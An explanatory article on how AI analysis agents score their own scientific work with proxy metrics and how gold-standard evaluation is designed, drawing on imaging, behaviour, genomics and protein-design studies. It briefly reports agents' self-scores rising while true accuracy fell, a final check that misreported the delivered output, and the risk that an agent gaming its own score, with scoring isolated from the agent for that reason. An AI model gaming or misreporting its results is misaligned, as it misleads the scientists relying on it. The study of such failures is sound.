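# Proxy metrics and gold-standard scores in automated scientific analysis

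## How an agent measures its own work and how others judge it

An analysis agent is a computer program that takes scientific data and a question and works towards an answer by writing and running code. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes the code, and ordinary software runs it and returns the output to the model. Such agents now count cells in microscope images, outline tumours in brain scans and follow flies through hours of video. Most work by trial and error, so they need a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. The measure they use is often different from the one a scientist would apply to the finished analysis, so an agent can keep improving by its own measure while the scientific quality of its analysis stays the same or declines.

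### The work cycle

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent writes code or calls a tool at each step, the code runs on the data, and the agent gets back an observation. The data affect the agent's final answer only through these observations. The agent returns that answer after some number of steps, and an evaluator outside the loop scores it.

When the answer is a program, the agent usually works by drafting a new version, debugging one that crashes, or improving one that works. Each version it could submit is a candidate. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the solution *s* that maximises an objective *O*(*s*, *E*), where *E* is the environment the agent works in, subject to Cost(*s*) ≤ *B*, a budget of time or money. For machine-learning tasks, *E* is the supplied data and *O* is performance on a test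 set that the agent does not have, so the agent cannot compute *O* while it works and needs another measure to guide it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches through many versions of a program to raise a quality metric, which somebody has to supply.

A recent medical study shows the cycle with good feedback and then without it. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four off-the-shelf coding agents thirteen segmentation tasks, which involve marking the pixels that belong to a structure such as a vessel, tumour or heart chamber. The agents had one set of labelled images to learn from and another for checking each version of their program. They checked it with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the reference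 outline) to 1 (perfect overlap). At the end of a session, each agent handed over one program, which the researchers froze and ran on new cases.

On those new cases the agents had no reference outlines. They could only look at pictures of their own results, edit the results, and give each revision a mark out of 100. Across the 2,107 cases that an agent changed, its mark rose in 91%, but the true Dice score rose in 50%. In one case the mark rose from 45 to 65 while Dice fell from 0.85 to 0.46.

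### Two scores for one result

The mark out of 100 is a proxy metric, the measure that an agent or the software running it uses during the work to decide whether a result is better. The true Dice score is the gold-standard score, the outside measure that represents the real objective and that people ultimately use to judge the result.

An invented example makes the relation easier to see. A biologist wants to know how many cells there are in a set of microscope images. The images carry no labels, so the agent writes programs that draw an outline around each cell, and it rates them by how smooth the outlines are. That is not a silly choice, because real cells do tend to have smooth edges and specks of dirt do not. The biologist has counted the cells by hand and kept the counts back. Her score is count accuracy: one minus the size of the error, as a fraction of the true count. The agent produces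 five candidates, in this order:

| Candidate | What the program does | Smoothness (proxy) | Cells found per 100 real ones | Count accuracy (gold standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outlines everything bright, specks included | 0.60 | 120 | 0.80 |
| B | Removes most of the specks | 0.70 | 104 | 0.96 |
| C | Blurs the image slightly first | 0.75 | 91 | 0.91 |
| D | Blurs more, so some neighbouring cells merge | 0.85 | 78 | 0.78 |
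| E | Blurs heavily, so clumps become single round blobs | 0.90 | 62 | 0.62 |

Candidate E is the best by smoothness, but B is the best by the count, and E is the worst, behind even the agent's first attempt. If the agent submits E, this is a case of regret, meaning that it submitted a candidate with a lower gold-standard score than one it already had. The selection gap is the best candidate's gold-standard score minus the submitted candidate's, here 0.96 − 0.62 = 0.34.

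Between A and B, removing specks made the outlines smoother and the count more accurate, but from B onwards every gain in smoothness reduced accuracy. This is over-optimisation, pushing a proxy so far that further gains on it no longer raise the gold-standard score, or even lower it. The old warning about turning a measure into a target is known as Goodhart's law.

The error would also affect the biological results. *CellFMCount* (Mohammed, Fonder and colleagues, 2025) describes how stem-cell researchers use such counts. They count all the nuclei in a field, count the cells carrying a marker for, say, young neurons, and calculate the percentage. Suppose 30 of 100 cells carry the marker and the biologist counts those 30 correctly. If she used candidate E's total of 62, she would report 48% instead of 30%.

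### What the outside score rests on

The hand counts in the example are ground truth, meaning labels or measurements that scientists accept as correct and can compare outputs against. Many analyses have no ground truth. For example, nobody has a list of correct values for a newly defined feature of how an animal moves. The usual substitute is a reference solution, which is a scientist's own accepted analysis.

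The two call for different tests. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, used both. Where they had ground truth, they scored the agent and the scientist against it and passed the agent if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) · score(scientist),

where ε is a small tolerance agreed with people in the field. An agent could therefore beat the scientist. Where they had only a reference solution, the agent passed if none of its outputs differed from the scientist's by more than ε. Under that rule a better answer than the scientist's, if it is different enough, counts as a failure.

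A validation score, a common kind of proxy, comes from labelled data set aside for use during development. A held-out test score comes from data that played no part in developing or selecting the result. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that competes in machine-learning contests, split the available labels into 80% for the agent to train on, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and 10% for choosing the winner afterwards. The contest's test set stayed separate.

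### Correlation, ordinary and rank

To say how closely a proxy follows the gold standard, researchers mostly use a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. The ordinary kind, Pearson's, measures how near the paired scores lie to a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, throws away the sizes and compares only the order. With *n* candidates and *d* the difference between a candidate's two ranks, and no ties, it is

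ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the cell example, candidates A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on smoothness, from lowest to highest, and 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 on count accuracy. The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.70. Pearson's correlation for the same scores is about −0.60. Both are negative, so higher smoothness tended to go with lower count accuracy. But over A, B and C alone the rank correlation is +0.50, and someone who checked the proxy on those three early candidates might well have approved it.

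An agent's scores for its own work can be used to compare different cases or successive revisions of one case, and the choice matters. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the scores that agents gave their own outlines had a rank correlation of 0.47 with true Dice across cases, so they were informative about which images were hard. To improve a result, an agent must instead judge whether a revised outline is better than the previous one for the same image. The scores identified the direction of change correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

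A correlation can also be high when the values themselves are far from correct. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sixteen microscopy analyses rebuilt from published studies, includes a task in which agents count small bright protein spots inside cell nuclei. One run's per-image counts had a correlation of 0.85 with the reference counts, but the run found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus in the unmodified cells, compared with 36 in the reference. Those counts may be good enough for a biologist who only wants to know which condition has more spots, but they are useless for finding how many spots there are.

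A rank correlation does not measure whether an agent's top choice is right, which matters because the agent submits only one candidate. *DataSense-Bench* (2026), in which agents rank five groups of training data by expected usefulness, therefore reports both the Spearman correlation for the whole ranking and whether the agent's first choice was the best of the five.

### Where the gap comes from

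A gap between proxy and gold standard can have three quite different causes, and a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

The proxy may measure a different quantity from the intended one. If an agent judges its cell counts by the smoothness of the cell outlines, averaging over a thousand more images would only measure smoothness more precisely. A control output, which is a result known beforehand to be good, bad or trivial, can quickly expose this problem. For example, a single disc covering the whole image has a perfectly smooth outline but gives a count of one cell.

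Pan and colleagues compared each run's output with ground truth and also had an AI model grade the method against an expert's checklist, which covered choice of tools, quality control, and documentation. Over 282 runs, the method grade correlated with the correctness of the result at only 0.29, and at 0.09 once they left out the runs with near-zero results. When a human expert graded twenty of the runs, the correlation was −0.03. That sample is small, but it suggests that a better grader would not have closed the gap and that another measure is needed, because a respectable method can still produce a wrong answer.

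A proxy can also measure the right quantity on the wrong images, or on too few of them. Suppose the biologist agrees to give the agent hand counts for some of the images. If those images are sparse, the cells have no neighbours to merge with, and even candidate E will look accurate. The number of cells per image varies widely in the collection that Mohammed and colleagues assembled, where images with a stain for all nuclei average 282 cells each and images in one of the other colour channels average 8.

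A small validation set can also rank programs wrongly by chance. Suppose each candidate's accuracy varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.10, independently for B and C. C will then beat B, the truly better program, about one time in four on four hand-counted images, but almost never on a hundred. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list this kind of chance variation among the reasons why validation and test scores diverge, along with using the same validation data both to guide the search and to pick the winner. It helps to have more labeled images, to choose ones that resemble those the program will later analyze, and to use fresh data for the final choice.

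The last cause is a bug in the code that computes an otherwise sensible proxy. In another run on the protein-spot task, the agent's final check reported 1,609 nuclei, but the table it delivered held 266 and the reference had 2,062. The check had counted an intermediate result instead of the delivered file. Counting the rows of the delivered table would have caught the error, but more data or a better metric would not have. Bugs can also inflate a validation score, and an agent that reports its own score may game it, which is why Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the scoring in a separate, fixed environment outside the agent's control.

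More than one of these can occur in the same run. Looking for the bug first usually makes sense, because it is the easiest to check and the other two can't be diagnosed if the score is miscalculated.

### Why use a proxy at all

Researchers can sometimes address these problems by letting the agent measure its work directly against the gold standard, at least in part, but they mostly don't, for good reasons.

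Labels take a lot of work to produce. Trained undergraduates clicked once on every nucleus in the 3,023 images of Mohammed and colleagues' collection, more than 430,000 clicks in all, and graduate students then reviewed and corrected their work. *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (Wang, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025) puts an ordinary laboratory's typical supply at 10 to 100 labelled images. Even a set that small can be a good enough proxy. Agents that used sets of this size to measure their own work wrote image-processing code that beat the tool makers' own on all three of the paper's tasks.

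Human judgement is also slow. A computer can score any number of candidates against existing labels, but without labels somebody has to look at each result, and agents produce many. In that study, each run generated 60 candidates, and the researchers repeated every set-up 20 times. That makes 1,200 sets of cell outlines for each set-up, too many for a biologist to inspect just to guide the agent's next step.

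Some labels have to be hidden from the agent even when they are readily available. An agent that can read the hand counts can write a program that reproduces them, and its score then doesn't measure how well the program will do on the next batch of images. Pan and colleagues withheld the ground truth and forbade agents to look up the published studies behind their tasks. Horstmann and colleagues typically let agents develop on 3 videos or other experimental inputs and graded them on 44, including those 3.

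### The order of the work

Anyone setting up such an agent needs to fix the gold standard before the agent runs, because a standard chosen afterwards tends to drift towards whatever the agent produced. The next step is to choose a proxy and test it against the gold standard on a few candidates and control outputs, while it is still easy to change. The proxy also needs checking during the run, since one that compares some candidates correctly may fail on others. The final candidate should be selected using data that did not guide the search, and the report should give the gold-standard score of the candidate the agent actually submitted.

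## Fixing the gold standard before the agent runs

Fixing a gold standard requires deciding what to compare the agent's output with and how closely the two must match. Benchmark designers often don't explain the second decision. Horstmann and colleagues documented both decisions for seven tasks in their study of fly behaviour, along with the mistakes they made in reaching them, so their procedure is a useful model.

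### Grading rules in the fly study

The experiments use optogenetics, a technique for controlling chosen nerve cells with light. About ten flies walk in a circular arena under a camera while the lights go on and off. The researchers want to know whether stimulating a particular group of cells changes how long each leg stays on the ground during a step. Answering that from raw video takes seven stages of software, each of which takes an expert hours to months to build.

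For every stage the researchers already had a scientist's solution, in most cases from published work. They wanted a grade that would tell them whether a scientist would be willing to use the agent's program instead. The general rules were the two described earlier. With ground truth, the agent's score had to be at least (1 − ε) times the scientist's, where ε is the tolerance. Without it, every output had to lie within ε of the scientist's:

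max*ᵢ* |agent*ᵢ* − scientist*ᵢ*| ≤ ε,

where *i* runs over all the outputs, so one bad value is enough to fail. In practice each stage needed its own version:

| Stage | What the program does | Standard | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follows each fly through the video | Hand-corrected tracks | Tracking accuracy at least equal to the scientist's |
| Keypoint tracking | Locates 21 points on each fly's body | Hand labels | Error at most 1.5 times the scientist's |
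| Registration | Converts pixels to millimetres from the arena's centre | Scientist's output | Several limits, such as a centre within 5 pixels |
| Feature computation | Calculates speeds, turning rates and similar features | Scientist's output | For most features, average error within 1% of a standard deviation |
| Walking classification | Marks the frames in which a fly is walking | Hand labels | Balanced accuracy at least 95% of the scientist's |
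| Gait segmentation | Marks when each leg is on the ground | Scientist's output | Agreement at least 95% of the scientist's own agreement with hand labels |
| Statistical comparison | Tests whether stimulation changes the time on the ground | Scientist's output | Same significance verdicts, or a p-value within 10% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on walking frames and the accuracy on other frames, so a program that labels every frame "not walking" scores 0.50. If the scientist's classifier scores 0.90, the agent needs to score 0.855.

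The rule for gait segmentation combines the two general rules. If the scientist's program agrees with hand labels 90% of the time, the agent's program must agree with the scientist's program at least 85.5% of the time. Requiring much more would make little sense, because the agent would have to copy errors in the scientist's program.

For a full pass in the stages that process whole videos, a program had to meet the rule on at least 95% of the videos, which allows about two failures in 44. A program that met the rule on average but failed on more videos than that got an intermediate grade. This suits the way laboratories work, since a scientist who has to check every video for failures hasn't saved much time.

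The researchers also learned to put the standard in the agent's instructions. Their first instructions for keypoint tracking had no success criteria, and the agents' programs were too inaccurate for the later stages. Once the instructions gave the error measure and a target, agents checked their own work against the target. Including these in the instructions does not reveal the test labels.

### How close is close enough

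Horstmann and colleagues set the tolerances with scientists in the field, taking into account how much valid solutions differ from one another and how much error the later analysis can tolerate. In keypoint tracking, for example, the later stages calculate leg speed from movement between frames, so one badly misplaced point distorts the speeds in several frames. The keypoint measure therefore averages the 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the error, so that it reflects large errors as well as typical ones. The instructions specified a median error of no more than half a pixel and a 95th percentile of no more than two pixels.

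A tolerance is still partly a matter of judgement, and it is worth finding out how much depends on it. The researchers graded the same 96 trials again with different tolerances. When they doubled the tolerances, 92% of trials kept their verdict, and when they halved them, 88% did. (Body tracking had a tolerance of zero, so there they moved the threshold by 0.05 in each direction.)

Most of the changes were in two stages, gait segmentation and feature computation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed gait segmentation in all three trials at the chosen tolerance but passed in all three at double the tolerance. At half the tolerance, every trial that had passed feature computation failed it. The tolerances barely affect the overall verdict on the agents, but anyone who quotes the result for either stage should also give the tolerance.

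An earlier benchmark shows why it matters where a threshold comes from. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 programming tasks drawn from 44 published papers. In one task, the agent writes a program to count cells in microscope images, and the program passes if its mean error is at most 30 cells. Horstmann and colleagues point out that some of the images contain as few as 9 cells, so a program that found no cells in such an image would still be within the limit for that image. They also found no recorded reason for the threshold, which differs from the criterion in the paper that the images came from.

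Nine experts reviewed the benchmark's tasks, and Chen and colleagues revised 41 instructions as a result. The experts received the instructions, the data description, the reference program and a marking scheme, but the pass thresholds are not listed among these materials. Horstmann and colleagues concede that a benchmark covering so many fields may be unable to avoid such slips. Someone setting up an agent for one laboratory can avoid them easily because there are only a few thresholds to check.

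### Errors in the standard itself

A reference solution is usually software and can have bugs. In the registration stage of the fly study, agents kept failing on the same few experiments. Horstmann and colleagues looked more closely and found that the error was in the reference, which had flipped coordinates. In feature computation, the reference code mishandled flips in angles, and the scientist's written definitions of some features contained errors that had survived several rounds of peer review.

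Sometimes the reference was fine but the criterion was too strict. Agents consistently failed on two features that describe how a fly's body moves, but their answers turned out to be acceptable. A third feature failed only because it depended on those two. The researchers gave each of the three its own test.

The reference can also contain a choice that nobody mentioned to the agent. The scientist's statistical analysis excluded steps that were not fully inside the lights-on or lights-off period. The instructions didn't mention this filter, and agents tended not to apply it. The researchers removed it from the reference, since agents can hardly be faulted for omitting something they weren't told to do. They also dropped an instruction to list pieces of track in a certain order, which only made grading easier. The grading code now matches the tracks itself.

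Researchers are supposed to fix the standard before the agent runs, but several of these faults were found only because agents had run. A sensible compromise is to run a pilot, correct the standard, freeze it, and then grade new runs. Each correction should have a reason that would hold even if no agent had ever tried the task, such as flipped coordinates. If agents keep missing a threshold, that is a good reason to recheck the threshold, but not enough to justify changing it.

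Faults of this kind are common enough that researchers have built tools to look for them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses language models to audit benchmark tasks, and tests it on 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors had confirmed. On 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, each of the five auditing models reported incomplete instructions more often than any other problem, between 31 and 78 times. Each also reported between 3 and 21 errors in the logic of the ground truth. Because the models disagree this much, an automated audit is best used as a list of places for a person to check.

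Even a flawless answer key may not test whether the agent analysed the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence*, agents built on the language model Claude answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence from the files, agents often noticed but kept their original answer, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. An easy way to check for this problem is to run the agent once without the data. If it still answers correctly, the question needs replacing, or the gold standard has to cover the intermediate results too.

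### When no ground truth can exist

Labelling cannot produce ground truth for some analyses, such as spatial transcriptomics. This technique maps gene activity across a slice of tissue by locating transcripts, the RNA molecules that active genes produce. To find out what each cell is doing, software has to draw the cell boundaries and assign every transcript to a cell.

Nobody knows the true gene activity of each cell in the slice, so the correct assignment of transcripts to cells is unknown too. Ishaque, Kharchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Cell Segmentation in Spatially Resolved Transcriptomics*, conclude that labelling by hand at this level is both impractical and ill-defined. Even a perfect outline of each cell wouldn't give the correct assignment, because transcripts drift away from their source and cells at different depths overlap in a flat image. A few misplaced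 transcripts can also make an immune cell look like a different kind of cell, because the tumour cell next to it may contain ten times as much messenger RNA.

Researchers use several substitutes, each of which can check part of the result:

| Substitute | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stains for cell membranes and other structures | Whether outlines follow visible cells | No set of stains marks every type of cell |
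| Gene activity measured in separated single cells | Whether the cells' profiles look realistic | The cells often come from other samples, and separating them can alter them |
| Pairs of genes that one cell should not use together | Contamination from neighbouring cells | Depends on the same single-cell measurements |
| Simulated tissue | Outlines and assignments, since the answer is known | Favours methods that share the simulation's assumptions |
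| Whole cells spread in one layer on a slide | Outlines under simple conditions | The cells don't overlap as they do in tissue |

Simple totals can make errors look like better detection. A program that splits cells in two will report more cells, and one that merges neighbouring cells will report more transcripts per cell. Ishaque and colleagues therefore recommend using several complementary measures and showing the trade-offs between them, instead of using one combined score.

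The substitute should also be independent of the agent's work. The developers of Baysor, one of the programs for this task, compared its outlines with a membrane stain only when the program had not used that stain to draw them. Likewise, if an agent can see the stain while it works, the stain is a proxy, and the gold standard has to come from something else. A pass under such a substitute is more accurately described as "consistent with the stain and the single-cell data" than as "correct".

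### When several analyses are defensible

In other cases an answer exists, but competent people disagree about it. In a 2018 project, 29 teams analysed the same data to see whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents instead of teams. They used that question and two others, each with its own dataset, and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. Of the 4,946 runs, 67% passed an AI auditor that looked for invalid methods and invented results. The runs that passed still disagreed. On the question of whether Americans who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their stated ideology, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The differences came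 from ordinary choices, such as how many other variables to control for and whether to combine survey years.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Agents that the researchers pushed hard to find support for the hypothesis reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. The auditor narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

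Other researchers have found similar variation. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed much as human teams do. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports differences even between runs with identical settings. It also acknowledges that the single human analyst used as a reference may have taken only one of several valid approaches. When a question has several valid approaches, an agent whose answer differs from one scientist's may not have made a mistake.

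One remedy is to narrow the question until the agent has few analytic choices left. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one of the 29 teams in the football study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. This is the right approach for a laboratory that wants its usual analysis done faster, because the goal is then to match the reference solution.

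If the question has to stay open, the standard should be a range of results from several sound analyses. Any list of acceptable choices drawn up in advance to define that range will probably be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses fell outside the categories they had prepared, and that in one example such a decision changed the conclusion. An unlisted choice should therefore go to a person for review rather than fail automatically. Human graders should also be warned that an unlisted choice may be sound, because Chen and colleagues noticed that graders with a marking scheme based on one type of model could overlook that another type does the job equally well.

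### Agreement between scientists

The difference between two experts' results on the same task is a natural guide to how far an agent's result may differ from either of theirs. Horstmann and colleagues suggest measuring this difference, dist(scientist₁, scientist₂), and using it to set the tolerance, although they did not do so themselves.

In the cell-counting example from the previous section, suppose a second biologist counts the same images and her totals differ from the first biologist's by an average of 4%. Candidate B, with a count accuracy of 0.96, then matches the first biologist's counts as closely as the second biologist does, and a threshold of 0.99 would require more precision than the hand counts have. Candidate C, at 0.91, matches them clearly less well than the second biologist does.

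*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repeating 39 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The first task is to extract 24 pieces of information from each paper. Three trained people did the same task, and the researchers scored each person's answers against those of the other two. The human score was 71.33 out of 100. The best agent scored 63.65, which is about nine-tenths of the human score but would look mediocre without that comparison.

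Setting the tolerance by how much experts disagree has limits. Experts with the same training can share a mistake, as happened with the faulty feature definitions in the fly study. And if two experts differ by 40%, a tolerance of 40% would accept almost any answer, so it would be better to find out why they disagree and rewrite the question.

### Language models as judges

Some outputs, such as a research plan or an interpretation of results, are hard to score with a formula. Experts can grade them, but slowly, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. Horstmann and colleagues did not use one for their pass/fail grades because they considered such judges too unreliable. ReplicatorBench relies heavily on them and measured how well they agree with people.

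How closely the judge's marks match human marks depends on the kind of work. For the extraction task, the judge compares a short answer with a reference answer. On 53 such answers, marks from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human marks, compared with 0.75 for a simple measure of shared wording.

For planning, running and interpreting a replication, agreement was lower. Three people marked each of 128 checkpoints, and their agreement with one another was 0.591 on Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is

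α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-4o's marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.659 with the human marks, and those of GPT-5, a newer model, had one of 0.525. The two models' correlation with each other was only 0.403.

The scores of 0.659 for GPT-4o's agreement with people and 0.591 for people's agreement with one another aren't directly comparable, because one is a correlation and the other is an alpha. If one rater's marks were all 20 points too high, alpha would fall but the correlation would not. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o agrees with people better than they agree with one another. The human score does show that part of the problem lies in the task, since even experienced researchers often disagreed about whether an agent had met a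 checkpoint.

The two judges gave very different scores to the same work. With GPT-4o as judge, the agent built on OpenAI's o3 model scored 94.54 for interpreting results, ahead of the GPT-5 agent at 91.26. With GPT-5 as judge, the o3 agent fell to 72.11 and the GPT-5 agent came first with 77.42. GPT-5 may have favoured its own output, but these figures don't establish that, because it also marked its own agent lower than GPT-4o had. With a pass mark of 80, both agents would have passed under GPT-4o and failed under GPT-5. Stronger models are now available and may do better. But GPT-5, the newer of the two judges, agreed less well with people than GPT-4o did, so a laboratory can't assume that upgrading the judge will help.

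Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, test a judge more informatively by treating it as a detector of mistakes. They separately count the mistakes it catches, the mistakes it misses and the correct work it flags. They also separate its verdicts by whether the agent comes from the judge's own model family. For a gold standard, the missed mistakes usually matter most, because each one lets a faulty analysis pass.

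On this evidence, a language model can reasonably compare short answers with a reference. For open-ended work, its scores are closer to a proxy than to a gold standard, and an expert should make the final decision.

### Writing the standard down

A page or two is usually enough. Before the first graded run, it should cover the following:

- **Output and purpose.** Name the file or value to grade and what scientists will use it for.
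- **Source of the standard.** Record whether it is ground truth, a reference solution or a set of substitutes, who made it, and which parts the agent can see.
- **Measure and tolerance.** Give the formula, the number and the reason for the number. Try it on the smallest and hardest inputs, such as an image with nine cells.
- **Consistency.** State how many inputs must pass individually, as well as any average.
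- **Free and fixed choices.** List what the agent must do in a set way, and who will review a reasonable choice that nobody foresaw.
- **Expert check.** Ask two people in the field to read the instructions, the reference and the criteria. If possible, have both do part of the task and measure how far apart they are.
- **Control outputs.** Grade the reference itself, an empty result and a run without the data. The first should pass and the other two should fail.
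- **Judge.** If a language model does any of the marking, record the model, version and instructions, and its agreement with experts on a sample.
- **Pilot and freeze.** Regrade some pilot runs with the tolerance doubled and halved, correct any faults, and date the final version. If it has to change later, write down why and grade every run again.

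## Choosing a proxy: lessons from imaging, genomics and protein design

After fixing the gold standard, a laboratory still has to give the agent a measure that it can compute by itself, perhaps thousands of times. Most fields already have several, and an agent will usually take whichever one its instructions or the standard software provides. Researchers have recently found that some popular metrics in biology put bad results above good ones. The way they found this out suggests a procedure for drawing up a shortlist:

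1. Name the decision that the result will serve.
2. List the errors that would change that decision.
3. Score some control outputs (known good, known bad and trivial) and drop any metric that puts them in the wrong order.
4. Look for cheap ways to raise the number without improving the analysis.
5. Check subgroups as well as the average.

Most of the evidence comes from studies that did not involve an AI agent. The studies of merging single-cell datasets, scoring predictions about genes and compressed cell-outlining models examine existing metrics that an agent would also use. AI systems did the work themselves in two cases. OpenAI's language models designed proteins, and a team of agents spent a month on a gene-prediction contest.

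### The decision and the errors that would change it

Protein design shows why choosing a proxy should start with the decision it will inform. A binder is a protein designed to stick to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Software can propose thousands of binders, but researchers have to make each one in a laboratory to find out whether it works. They therefore rank the designs by how confidently a structure-prediction program, such as AlphaFold, predicts that the two proteins fit together. They use this ranking to decide which few dozen to make, so the proxy should be judged by how many of the designs near the top actually bind.

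Overath, Rygaard and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, gathered laboratory results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets, of which only 11.6% bound. A score that rejected every design would be right 88% of the time, so accuracy is a poor way to compare scores. The team therefore compared them by average precision, which is high when the true binders come first in the ranking. One common score, ipAE, averages the predicted error in the position of one protein's parts relative to the other's. A newer one, ipSAE, uses only the pairs of parts that the structure-prediction program places with reasonable confidence, so floppy ends far from the contact don't worsen the score. Calculated with AlphaFold 3, ipSAE had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE.

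That is a useful gain, but designers usually filter by such scores before they order anything, so the comparison applies to designs that already looked promising.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design binders by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. The older collection had a similar rate, 11.6%, but its targets and filtering were different, so we can't tell from these figures which approach is better. In both cases, about nine in ten designs that had seemed worth making failed in the laboratory, so an agent that reports only a high confidence score has not yet shown that its design works.

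For image analysis, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2024), developed with a large group of experts, gives detailed guidance on the first two steps. The user first decides whether the problem is classifying a whole image, detecting objects, labelling pixels, or outlining each object separately. The user then fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric, including what the scientist cares about, what the objects look like, how good the labels are and what the program can output. Decision trees lead from the fingerprint to suitable metrics, with warnings about the weaknesses of each.

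The biologist in the earlier cell-counting example could use it as follows. She needs to know how many cells there are but not their exact shape, so her problem is detection. Her fingerprint would include small objects, objects that touch, and images that may contain no cells. Because cells touch, she should avoid a pixel-overlap measure such as Dice: merging two neighbours changes very few pixels but loses a whole cell. Because they are small, a slightly misplaced outline can ruin the overlap between a found cell and a real one, so it is better to match them by the distance between their centres. A standard score for detection is then

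F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of real cells found, FP the number of false ones and FN the number missed. Suppose candidate B found all 100 real cells and 4 specks, while candidate E found 62 cells and missed 38. F1 is 0.98 for B and 0.77 for E, which is the right order. It also exposes an error that a count conceals. A program that misses 20 cells and reports 20 specks gets the total exactly right, but its F1 is only 0.80.

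The guide is for users who have labelled images. They can't use it to judge whether outline smoothness, or any other measure that needs no labels, is a safe substitute for labels, because that requires control outputs.

### Testing metrics on control outputs

The clearest example comes from single-cell sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Researchers often want to combine samples from several laboratories, but technical differences between samples, called batch effects, can be larger than the biological differences. Integration software is designed to remove batch effects by giving each cell new coordinates, called an embedding, that place cells of the same type together whichever sample they came from. It can fail by leaving batch effects in place or by erasing real differences between cell types.

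A popular way to score the result is the silhouette. For cell *i*,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to the other cells in its own group and *b* its average distance to the cells in the nearest other group. Values near 1 mean that the groups are well separated. To check that cell types stay apart, researchers group cells by type and look for a high value. To check that batches are mixed, they group cells of one type by batch and calculate 1 − |*s*|, which is highest when *s* is near zero.

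Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, point out a flaw in the batch version, which compares a cell's own batch only with the nearest other batch. Take four equally large samples, two from each of two sites. Suppose a cell is on average 1 unit from cells in its own sample, 1 unit from those in the other sample at its site, and 10 units from those at the other site. Then *a* = *b* = 1, so *s* = 0 and the score is a perfect 1, although the two sites have not mixed at all.

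To see whether this happens in practice, they prepared versions of real data in increasing order of quality: one with no integration, one with only a mild correction through the choice of genes, and one from proper integration software. For the bone-marrow data, they added a version with stronger batch removal. A sound metric should score these versions in order of quality.

| Data | Cells | Batch silhouette | Cell-type silhouette |
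|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples from two sites | 24,704 | Favoured worse versions | Nearly equal for no correction and mild correction |
| Bone marrow, full set | 69,249 | Favoured worse versions | Nearly equal for no correction and mild correction |
| Lung atlas | 584,944 | Right order, small differences | Similar for mild correction and proper integration |
| Breast atlas | 51,367 | Reverse order | Right order |

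One set of controls is not enough to test a proxy, because someone who tested the batch silhouette on the lung atlas alone would have kept it. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found this metric in 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals.

Their fix, called BRAS, makes *b* the average distance to cells in all the other batches. In the example above, *b* becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, *s* becomes 0.86, and the score falls from 1 to 0.14. BRAS ranked all their real and simulated datasets correctly, as did CiLISI, a measure of how well batches mix in each cell's immediate neighbourhood. For the real data, the correct order partly depends on accepting that proper integration worked. The simulations are more convincing because the researchers set the strength of the batch effect themselves.

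One of the simulated controls had neither a batch effect nor distinct cell types, as if the software had removed both. A batch-mixing score alone can't detect that failure, so the paper recommends pairing it with a measure of whether clusters of cells still match the known cell types, such as the adjusted Rand index.

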